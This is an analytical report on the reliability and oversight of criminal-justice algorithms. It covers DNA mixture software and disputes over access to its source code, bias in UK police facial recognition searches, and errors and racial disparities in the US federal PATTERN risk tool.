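The prosecution in *Pickett* relied on 36 TrueAllele validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of the seven, and the seventh acknowledges his guidance. Four of the published studies used laboratory-made samples of known composition, and the other three used real casework. Two computer scientists who advised the court, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, counted 35 of the 36 studies as involving law enforcement agencies or people from Cybergenetics.

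That count combines two kinds of tester. A police laboratory that tries a program on its own samples did not write the program, so its results are more independent than the developer's. It does have a stake in the outcome, as the New Jersey judges observed, because it wants to keep using the tool. But an adopting laboratory has to validate the program locally in any case, so outsiders' access to the data matters more.

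In 2016 a New York judge excluded STRmix results from the murder trial of Oral Nicholas Hillary, as STRmix's competitor Cybergenetics reported in *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016). A central reason was that the state police laboratory, which had produced the DNA data, had not validated STRmix internally. Many laboratories keep their internal validation studies in their own files, where accreditation assessors can read them. Some have put summaries online, and Butler and colleagues found others through a Brooklyn public defender's website.

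STRmix offers defence experts access in two steps. Its *Abbreviated Non Disclosure and Confidentiality Agreement* (2021) covers the software and its manuals, including a guide to validation, but excludes the source code. An expert who wants to inspect the code must sign a separate agreement. TrueAllele's developer lets outsiders test the program online and publishes its method, but the terms it offered Pickett for reading the code were severe:

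- The expert had to read the code on the company's computer, at a time and place of its choosing, under supervision and on video.
- The expert could take notes only by hand and had to give them to the company afterwards.
- A breach carried an automatic fine of $1,000,000.

Cybergenetics later dropped the demand for the notes but kept most of the rest. Adams objected that he could not run the code or email colleagues in biology and statistics for help. The program has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it. Handwritten notes are inadequate for reviewing that much code.

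### State v. Pickett

Corey Pickett's case began with a shooting in Jersey City in April 2017 that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Traditional analysis linked Pickett to two samples from the mask but could not interpret the rest, including every swab from the guns. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele's results linked him to the revolver too but did not link his co-defendant to any sample.

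At the time, New Jersey used the Frye test, which requires a method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. After Perlin had testified for two days, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that they could prepare their questions. The trial judge refused in June 2020, and the appeal judges reversed that decision on 3 February 2021. They held that a defendant who shows a particular need may see, under a protective order, the code of novel software of this kind and records of its testing, bugs and changes. A trial judge must weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the developer's property and anything else particular to the case.

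Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused such requests for TrueAllele. The New Jersey judges found that many of those courts had repeated a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling that rested on Perlin's testimony and two studies he had helped to write. New Jersey also had its own precedent, in which a court-ordered review of a breathalyser's code had found errors that affected its results in prosecutions.

On 16 February, prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that the opinion relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code*, 2021). STRmix (2021) published a reply the same day, alleging that some briefs in the case misdescribed its software. The complaint has some substance. Early in the opinion, the judges say that analysts discovered STRmix's errors after the company had to reveal its code, but much later they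 accept the state's point that testing had found them first.

The opinion is also unclear about how much harm the errors did. It says that STRmix produced false results in sixty cases. Heimdahl and Matthews wrote that one error affected sixty cases and led to new ratios in 24 of them, while a newspaper report in a footnote to the opinion suggests that the old and new ratios were the same. These problems don't weaken the argument from FST, where reading the code exposed the undisclosed rule.

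### Testing the outputs or reading the code

Developers say the way to test a program is to run it on samples with known contributors and check its results. SWGDAM's 2015 guidelines for these programs take that approach and do not require a code review. Perlin called the source code immaterial to a criminal case. The knife example gives the developers some support, since a programmer could code the drop-out calculation perfectly and still mislead a court by setting the drop-out rate too high.

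Tests have a different weakness, since they cover only the samples somebody thought to include. Heimdahl and Matthews pointed out that software can be right on every tested sample and wrong on one that differs slightly, and they considered the TrueAllele studies small. If a fault affects one mixture in 1,000, a study of 300 random mixtures has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Even if the fault occurs, the tester may not recognise it, as FST still produced an ordinary-looking ratio when it dropped a locus.

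An expert who can read the code and run it can look for unusual branches and design samples that trigger them. Adams wanted that access. Such access seems the right default when a program's result is important to a prosecution, with a protective order to keep the code from competitors. At oral argument in *Pickett*, New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the state.

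Outsiders can also compare programs. Researchers at Clarkson University have run EuroForMix, an open-source program, on validation samples with known non-contributors and published the results. In one case they first adjusted it to behave more like FST. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, cites FST in arguing that forensic software should have public code. Agreement between two programs is reassuring, though they could still share a mistaken assumption.

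### The NIST review

NIST set out to use public evidence to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation. It collected journal articles, comparisons between laboratories, proficiency test results and whatever internal validation studies it could find online. It published a draft report in June 2021, received 63 sets of comments and issued the final version in December 2024.

In their review, Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for judging whose DNA is in a mixture, but they also found that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge how reliable the practice is. They say that a court can learn little about a particular case from a general claim of reliability, and that anyone assessing a case needs results from known samples of similar complexity. Good results on two-person mixtures, for example, are of little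 help when a suspect may have contributed a twentieth of the DNA in a four-person mixture.

After reading the comments, the team gave up its aim of making an overall assessment. It concluded that better public data would still not have made one possible, because no true likelihood ratio exists to compare the results with. Testers can still check a program's ratios as a group. If its model is correct, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and anyone with enough validation data can count how many do. The lack of a true value is therefore a poor reason for keeping the data private.

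Several laboratories objected that accreditation assessors had already reviewed their studies, and invited the NIST team to look at them privately. The team declined, saying that a private review would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST's authors. This was right for a review of public evidence, although a private inspection might still have found mistakes. Laboratories have a more serious concern about their volunteers' genetic privacy, but researchers have published sets of mixture data.

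Developers also challenged the draft's use of proficiency tests. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) examined the draft's count of errors across 69 sets of results. One of its co-authors, John Buckleton, is a developer of STRmix and co-wrote the clarification about FST. The final review moved its tables of test results into a supplement. It also encouraged SWGDAM and OSAC to set minimum requirements and a standard format for validation data, and to recommend making the data public.

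### Training and proficiency tests

The FBI's quality standards require analysts to complete training and pass a competency test before starting casework, and to take external proficiency tests twice a year after that. Learning to operate mixture software is a small part of the preparation. The analyst also has to estimate the number of contributors, choose the two explanations that the program will compare, and recognise when a mixture is outside the laboratory's validated range. Four-person mixtures were outside that range for FST, so analysts should not have used the program on them.

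Analysts also have to explain the result, which even careful readers find difficult to understand. The *Pickett* opinion describes the ratio as comparing the probability that the defendant contributed with the probability that somebody else did, which is the mistake in the knife example. A likelihood ratio of this kind also doesn't show how or when the DNA got there. A large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce similar figures.

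Regular proficiency tests may not show whether an analyst can interpret a faint three-person DNA mixture. Butler and colleagues found that the tests mostly use single-source samples and simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider, added a test for probabilistic genotyping in 2022. An analyst who takes only the easier tests can pass them all without ever interpreting a faint three-person mixture outside a real case.

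### Courts and standards in 2025 and 2026

Several courts have already ruled on whether juries may hear evidence from DNA mixture software, but SWGDAM's new validation guidelines were still a draft in 2026.

In 2023, New Jersey replaced the Frye test with the federal Daubert factors, under which a judge considers a method's reliability as well as its acceptance. Judge Marc Lemieux applied these factors to STRmix in March 2025, in the case of Paul Caneiro, whom prosecutors accused of murdering four relatives in 2018. One of Caneiro's lawyers, Tamar Lerer, had argued Pickett's appeal. Lemieux refused to exclude the results, and the order from the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) names the two versions of STRmix that produced them. In a 212-page ruling, he found that STRmix had withstood repeated testing, according to NBC News' *N.J. judge allows use of powerful DNA tool in quadruple murder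 trial*.

Courts can revisit such rulings. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, which courts had accepted for more than a century. Pease, Strauss and Goff, in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, expect the decision to influence challenges to other forensic methods. A defendant who found a serious fault in a DNA program could cite that fault to request a new hearing.

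Oklahoma's highest criminal court was less receptive to arguments about code. NonDoc's *Court of Criminal Appeals allows use of 'BulletProof,' probabilistic genotyping software program* (2026) reports that on 18 December 2025 the court upheld Patrick Napoleon's conviction for a stabbing in Tulsa. A police laboratory could not include or exclude him as a contributor to DNA on a sock and a pair of trousers. Before his second trial, prosecutors paid a private company, Sorenson Forensics, to analyse the data with the program BulletProof, and the result strongly supported his being the main contributor.

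Napoleon argued that the trial judge could not assess the program's reliability without the source code. The appeal judges disagreed and found that the program satisfied the Daubert factors. At the hearing before the second trial, Sorenson's chief executive had testified that other states' courts and the FBI used software of this type. That testimony is evidence of acceptance, but it provides little information about BulletProof's error rate on mixtures like those in the case. The decision is published, so Oklahoma prosecutors can now rely on it when they offer results from similar programs.

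## Facial recognition searches of the UK Police National Database

Police in the UK can search about 19 million photographs of people they have held in custody for a face that matches a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's camera. The search runs on the Police National Database (PND), an intelligence system that forces across the country share. The government paid an independent laboratory to test the face-matching algorithm and published the full results, whereas outsiders in the DNA cases had to fight for access to code and test data. However, police chiefs had known about the algorithm's bias for more than a year before the results were published.

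### How a search works

The government created the PND after an inquiry prompted by the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national intelligence system. It went live in 2011 and holds data from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, and from other bodies such as Police Scotland and the National Crime Agency. Its photographs are custody images, which officers take when they detain someone at a police station, so the person pictured may never have been convicted.

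A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media. Software from Cognitec extracts the features of the face and scores each custody image for similarity to the probe. The system returns a candidate list, with the most similar faces first. The police can limit the length of the list and set the score threshold for inclusion. If no custody image reaches the threshold, the list is empty.

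A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If the operator thinks one of them shows the same person, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results stresses that a match is intelligence, not evidence. It can give officers a name to investigate, but they must corroborate it before acting on it.

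The search can fail by missing a suspect whose photograph is in the database, or by returning somebody else. A false match leaves the person in the probe image unidentified and puts the person in the custody photograph at risk of becoming a suspect because they resemble a stranger.

### Ten years of use before the independent test

The Metropolitan Police began searching its own custody images by face in 2008 but restricted access to small specialist teams. Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)* to Parliament, write that all users of the Police National Database (PND) could search it by face from 2013, and the Home Office gives the same year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, put the start in 2014.

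The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021 and ran tests in 2022. Wilding and Boffey report that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. The police were already using the new version on live cases. The old version was much less accurate and had some similar faults, so going back to it would hardly have helped.

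In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. At the time, the Home Office was working to increase the number of searches significantly. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that NPL had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

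### What the laboratory tested

The full results are in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the Police Cadets. For the reference database, it used about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

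In 3,513 searches, the reference database included the volunteer's own custody-style photograph. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, NPL left the volunteer's photograph out, so any candidate returned was wrong. Such a search counted as a false positive if it returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

The table gives the results at five thresholds. The second column covers searches where a correct match existed, and the other columns cover searches where there was none.

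| Threshold | True match returned | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

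At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers and 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers, compared with 0.04 per cent for white volunteers. It was also higher for women than for men, and for people under 42 than for older people. NPL found all of these differences statistically significant.

A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but some differences between groups remained. The algorithm found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3 per cent of the white volunteers and 86.9 per cent of the Black volunteers. A missed match does not harm the person the algorithm fails to find, though it may matter a great deal to a victim.

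The Home Office says that the algorithm returned the true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the police's operational setting. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the chief constables, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was. In NPL's table, the algorithm found only 97.4 per cent of true matches at a threshold of 0.85, so the police's threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower. That is the range in which the groups' false positive rates clearly differ.

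The claim of over 99 per cent applies to clear photographs, and real searches are harder. NPL's test photographs were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a camera above a shop door may capture a small, blurred face from the side. The custody images can also be poor. Inspectors in Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of those from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

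The PND is also about a hundred times larger than NPL's reference database. A larger database contains more lookalikes, so a live search with a photograph of the same quality and at the same threshold would probably return more wrong people than the table shows.

### What "almost 100 times" compares

Wilding and Boffey wrote that, at certain settings, the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times more often than for white women. The figure comes from the rates at a threshold of 0.80, which were 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for white women. When the probe image showed a woman who was not in the reference database, the search returned somebody else about one time in ten if she was Black and about one time in a thousand if she was white.

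These are rates per search. The risk of wrongful arrest also depends on who the police search for and what officers do with the results, so a Black woman is not necessarily 100 times as likely as a white woman to be wrongly arrested.

The ratio between the rates for Black and white women is imprecise because searches for white women produced so few false matches. The test included 82 white women and about ten searches for each volunteer, so their rate of 0.1 per cent is roughly one false match in 800 searches. A second false match would have cut the ratio by about half. The rate for Black women is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for white women.

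The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold, so a police force could truthfully report a smaller ratio after choosing a more harmful setting. The rate for Black women was 12 times the rate for white women at 0.75 and about five times at 0.70. But the system was worse for both groups at 0.70, where nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a wrong candidate.

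NPL also estimated how the errors would be divided between groups if the probe images matched the mix of people the police arrest. Black women made up about 1 per cent of arrests but, with a threshold of 0.70, would make up 9 per cent of the wrong candidates at the top of the lists. White men made up 69 per cent of arrests and would make up 29 per cent of those wrong candidates. NPL noted that the choice of probe images can affect the balance between groups more than the algorithm's bias does. In this example, white men would still be the largest group of wrong candidates because the police search for so many of them.

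The Home Office's summary says the problem arises in "a limited set of circumstances". This is true in that a search with a clear image will nearly always rank the right person first if their photograph is in the database. But the police probably often search for people who aren't in it, since they can't know beforehand whether they have ever detained the person in the picture.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

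After learning of the bias, the NPCC ordered a higher threshold, but it reversed the decision after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, but Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, reports that the NPCC told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and reversed it later that month.

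Police forces complained that the higher threshold lost them leads. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey describe, it cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. The documents record both a significant reduction in the impact of the bias and a significant loss of "operational effectiveness". Forces said a tactic that had once worked now gave results of limited benefit.

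If those percentages applied to all of the roughly 25,000 searches that police make each month, 14,000 searches would give the operator at least one face to look at under the lower threshold, compared with 3,500 under the higher one. Raising the threshold would leave police with 10,500 fewer candidate lists a month.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 10,500 lists contained the right person. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 kept about 93 per cent of the true matches. If live images scored like the test photographs, nearly all of the lost lists would have contained only wrong people. But blur lowers the score of a true match, so the higher threshold may have excluded many real suspects.

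The police could have found out fairly easily by running a sample of searches at both thresholds, following up the extra candidates from the lower one and counting how many were the right person. The reported complaints concern how many leads the system returned, which is a poor measure of its value when some of those leads are innocent people. The later inspection found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the searches, according to Biometric Update.

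The forces still had a reasonable case. A detective with one bad picture of a violent attacker would rather look through some wrong faces than get an empty list, and a false candidate does little harm if an operator rejects it within a minute. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, also wanted more searches, and in 2025 it recommended that forces check images against the available databases before closing any investigation (*UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, Biometric Update, 2025).

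Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches harm the people concerned and waste police time.

The police could also have kept the lower threshold for the most serious crimes only, with a stricter review, or asked for newer software. NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, but a later algorithm was available in version 5.9 by 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An upgrade would have needed its own validation, but the police kept using the old version for much longer than that should have taken.

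### Whether human review protects people

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match by eye, and the Home Office says these safeguards were in place long before the NPL report. After NPL's findings, the police reissued training and guidance to remind users of the checks.

NPL did not test the operators' checks, so its results can't show how many wrong candidates operators catch. Checking candidates is harder than comparing two random faces, because the algorithm has already picked the most similar faces out of 19 million. An operator may also trust a high-ranking candidate too readily, a form of automation bias. Even a good review may not remove the disparity. If operators rejected 95 per cent of wrong candidates in every group, false matches would fall by 95 per cent, but the rate for Black women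 would still be higher than the rate for white women by the same ratio.

Two sets of findings from November 2026 test the Home Office's argument. One comes from an HMICFRS inspection of how forces use these searches, which Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood had requested a year earlier. The other comes from the Home Office's own survey of PND users. It received 779 replies, 13 per cent of those eligible, so respondents may not be typical.

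Nearly two-thirds of the respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update. Some may have read the reissued guidance without thinking of it as training. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers got this wrong or were unsure. These results are alarming because the safeguard depends on users understanding the limits of a match.

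The inspectors found a similar weakness among investigators, who receive the match after the operator has approved it. Existing guidance and training are mostly for PND operators. HMICFRS warned in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they must corroborate a match. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search.

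This has affected real cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. Auditors also found that users had submitted images that were blurred or contained several faces.

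Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their search records, which should reveal such problems. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the NPCC's figures for England and Wales:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
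| Had an auditor without access to the PND | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figures add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales, so it seems only 12 forces could show that they had met the requirement. Some of the 22 forces with missing or incomplete returns may have done the audits without reporting them properly, but the NPCC could not have known the results.

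By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from PND face searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey describe. This is weak evidence that none took place, because forces record the searches inconsistently. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to a wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites two earlier wrongful arrests, including that of a man whom police held for nine hours. Some forces also search local databases with other systems, so a wrongful arrest after a face search may not involve the PND.

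Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match, and the inspectors didn't find that the review usually fails. HMICFRS considers the searches a valuable tool that has reduced the need to circulate suspects' pictures in the media. But the Home Office relied on the review to make a known bias acceptable, so it should have measured how well operators and investigators catch false matches. The survey and audit figures suggest that it had too little information to know this.

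### What the regulator knew

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned about the bias in the last week of November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney complained that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office published the NPL report on 4 December 2025, the day before her statement.

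Because of the delay, the ICO could not question the decision to lower the threshold when the police made it. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of research, and asked the Home Office to consider how it would keep regulators informed in future.

Anyone can now recalculate NPL's error rates from the published tables, which is better access than defendants had to most of the DNA software. But outsiders can do less with the tables because the police have refused to disclose their threshold. The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and 71.6 per cent at 0.70, and outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the one at the police's setting. It is also unclear whether the operators saw these rates before the public did.

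The ICO has audited how five forces use facial recognition. The forces accepted each of its 107 recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO asked for senior oversight, clear records and checks on accuracy and bias. Forces complied less well with the rules when searching stored images than when using live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

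Essex Police responded differently from the NPCC. It paused its live facial recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Live scanning affects the public more immediately, since officers may stop someone within minutes of an alert, and a single force can suspend it more easily than a national service. Still, the Essex decision shows that a force can stop using a system while it investigates the errors.

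HMICFRS also found that searches still included custody images that forces should have deleted under existing rules. A 2012 High Court ruling had already dealt with unlawful retention. Keeping these images exposes people who should no longer be in the database to false matches.

### The replacement algorithm

In late 2026 the police were still using the Cognitec algorithm. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, another facial recognition company, for a new national service. It first expected to introduce the algorithm in 2026 but now plans to make it available in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

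The National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm on the same volunteers and a reference database of the same size (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. With a threshold between those scores, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody when the volunteer was absent, so the results were the same for every group.

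This is a much better result than Cognitec's, where no setting achieved both. But some groups in the test were still small. None of the 60 Black women produced a false match, yet the true rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. The test also used the same clear photographs and small reference database as before, so the gap between the scores and the safe threshold could differ in live searches.

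Differences between groups can also return at other settings. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, although the variation by ethnicity and sex fell just short of statistical significance. A much higher threshold causes the algorithm to miss matches. At 7,727, it found 90.2 per cent of Black women and 95.3 per cent of Black men. The Home Office's claim that the new algorithm has no statistically significant bias therefore applies to particular settings.

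The police will again have some say in those settings. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that NPL's results and other evidence will guide the initial settings, and that the service will be monitored in use. The police can then consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The events of 2024 could therefore recur if blurred images produce too many empty lists and forces ask for a lower threshold. The Home Office had planned an operational test for early 2026. A useful gate for the new system would be a maximum false positive rate for every group on images from real cases, with a rule that nobody may change the threshold without repeating the test.

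### The planned law

No comprehensive law governs police use of facial recognition in the UK. Forces rely on general laws and national guidance, and HMICFRS found that some had no policy of their own. The Home Office opened a public consultation, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), on the day it published the NPL reports. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026.

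In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government announced a new law and an independent watchdog on 4 November 2026. It intends to introduce both through its Police Reform Bill. Biometric Update reports that the watchdog would have the power to pause deployments and that police would need evidence from independent tests that a system does not discriminate by age, sex or race.

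HMICFRS made 16 recommendations of its own a week later. It wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027, and the Home Office to have the new national system and mandatory training in place by December 2027. It also wants forces to collect enough information to assess whether the searches work.

A watchdog that knew no more than the ICO did in 2024 could have made little use of a power to pause deployments. To prevent another such reversal, the law would have to require the police to send the watchdog their test results as soon as they receive them, along with the threshold in use and any plan to change it.

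## Risk scores in US federal prisons and pretrial courts

British police knew how many leads they lost with a higher face-search threshold, but nobody had measured how useful those leads were. Dane County in Wisconsin tried to measure how useful a risk score was. From 2017 to 2019, the officials who decide whether arrested people must pay to go free saw the score in a random half of cases. The US federal prison system introduced its own score in a more usual way in January 2020. The developers tested it on old records, staff began using it on everyone, and reviewers later found mistakes.

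### What PATTERN measures

The First Step Act, which became law on 21 December 2018, required the Justice Department to create a system for assessing every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. The department's tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for 15 items. Age and criminal history usually count most. Other items cover past violence, misconduct in prison, education, drug treatment and completed courses.

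Men and women have separate pairs of scales. One scale in each pair predicts general reoffending (a return to federal prison or almost any new arrest within three years), and the other predicts arrest for violence. Each total puts the prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category, and the higher of the two categories is the prisoner's overall risk level.

Suppose a 28-year-old man has five criminal history points, no record of violence or misconduct, and an untreated drug problem, and is enrolled in a high-school equivalency course. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), published by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, includes the scoring guide. On the general scale, he gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, and loses 1 for the course. His total of 43 makes him medium risk,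 because the low-risk range ends at 39. Completing four prison courses would take off 9 points and turning 30 would take off 7, so either would make him low risk.

An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days that he meets the Bureau of Prisons' conditions, or 15 days if he stays at minimum or low risk over two assessments. The credits count towards early supervised release, home confinement or a place in a halfway house. A medium- or high-risk prisoner must also petition the warden before the Bureau will apply his credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. People convicted of certain offences, including many violent and sexual ones, can't earn credits whatever their risk score.

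### A 210-day deadline

The First Step Act gave the Department of Justice 210 days to develop and release the system. A partial government shutdown took up some of that time, and the National Institute of Justice did not hire the three developers until April 2019. The department's report, *The First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2019), is dated 19 July, 210 days after the Act became law.

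The developers built the model from the records of 149,269 people who left federal prison in fiscal years 2009 to 2013, and tested it on 73,701 who left in the next two years. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The four scales had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80, higher than those of most such tools in US prisons.

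The Department of Justice then held two listening sessions with advocates and other members of the public, and took advice from an expert committee that the First Step Act required. *The First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2020) sets out the department's response. The revised tool, version 1.2, had almost the same accuracy as the earlier version, and the Bureau of Prisons began using it in January 2020.

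PATTERN was soon also used to decide whom to release first during the pandemic. On 3 April 2020, a coalition of more than 220 organisations expressed "grave concerns" about this use in The Leadership Conference's *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020). The developers had tested the tool as a predictor of reoffending over three years, which is a different risk from that of a virus in a crowded prison.

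### Errors found after the launch

In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two researchers who had not helped build the tool, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review it. They received the data and the code. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that they found three items with the wrong number of points. On the women's violence scale, for example, criminal history could add 20 points instead of 10. The department had also published the wrong cut-off between minimum and low risk for men.

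Other mistakes had affected the weights. The developers had counted each day of work in the prison industries programme as a separate completed work programme, treated people who merely took part in a course as having finished it, and used age at release instead of age at assessment. The Bureau scored these items as the published descriptions required, but applied weights calculated from data that had been coded differently.

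Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. Hester, Labrecque and the Bureau's research staff then rescored everyone in custody on 28 November 2020, and about 11 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women moved to another category. Of the men, 5,130 (4.2 per cent) crossed the important line between low and medium risk. If the provisional correction was right, the version in use had rated 2,793 of them too high and 2,337 too low.

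The Bureau promised to rescore the people affected and make sure that the errors harmed nobody. It corrected the points first but kept the old weights, which came from faulty data, until the department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022. By then, prisons had used those weights for more than two years.

Accuracy tests probably would not have exposed these mistakes. Version 1.2 had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 with the errors in it, and the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. A model can rank people well on average and still put thousands of them on the wrong side of a cutoff. The reviewers found the errors by reading the code and data, as Adams did with New York's DNA software.

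They also found them within a few months. The deadline is a fair excuse for much of the haste in 2019, but the department had another six months between publishing PATTERN and using it. It could have had the code reviewed then, alongside the public comment.

### The latest revalidation

The 2024 revalidation covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. The AUCs for their last assessments ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, depending on the scale and the length of follow-up. On the general scale, the share of men who reoffended within three years rose sharply with risk category, from 9.6 per cent at minimum risk to 31.4 per cent at low, 58.9 per cent at medium and 77.5 per cent at high.

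The risk scores are much less informative about violence. Of the men rated medium or high risk on the violence scale, 68 per cent were not arrested for violence in the next three years. The women's violence scale rated only 56 women high risk, and 12 of them were arrested for violence in that time.

On the general scale, women rated medium risk reoffended at nearly the same rate as men with that rating (55.8 per cent for women). But the scale had rated 64 per cent of the women who reoffended as minimum or low risk, compared with 30 per cent of the men. This gap arises because the scale places far fewer women than men in the higher categories, which also means that fewer women who don't reoffend get a higher rating.

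The table gives the general results for men by race over three years. A minus sign in the last column means that men in that group reoffended less often than white men with the same score, so the tool overstated their risk by comparison.

| Group | Reoffended | Rated medium or high | Rated medium or high among those who did not reoffend | Difference from white men with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
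| White | 43.2% | 38.0% | 19% | – |
| Black | 50.0% | 59.1% | 41% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 39.2% | 23% | −4.3 points |
| Asian | 27.7% | 26.0% | 12% | −9.3 points |
| Native American | 72.4% | 65.3% | 41% | +12.5 points |

Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were about twice as likely as white men to have been rated medium or high risk. Part of that gap would remain even with a perfectly calibrated score, because the groups reoffend at different rates. The last column is stronger evidence of a fault in the score, since it compares people with equal scores. The difference in that column was larger for Black women, at 7.9 points, and had grown since the previous year's study for both Black men and Black women.

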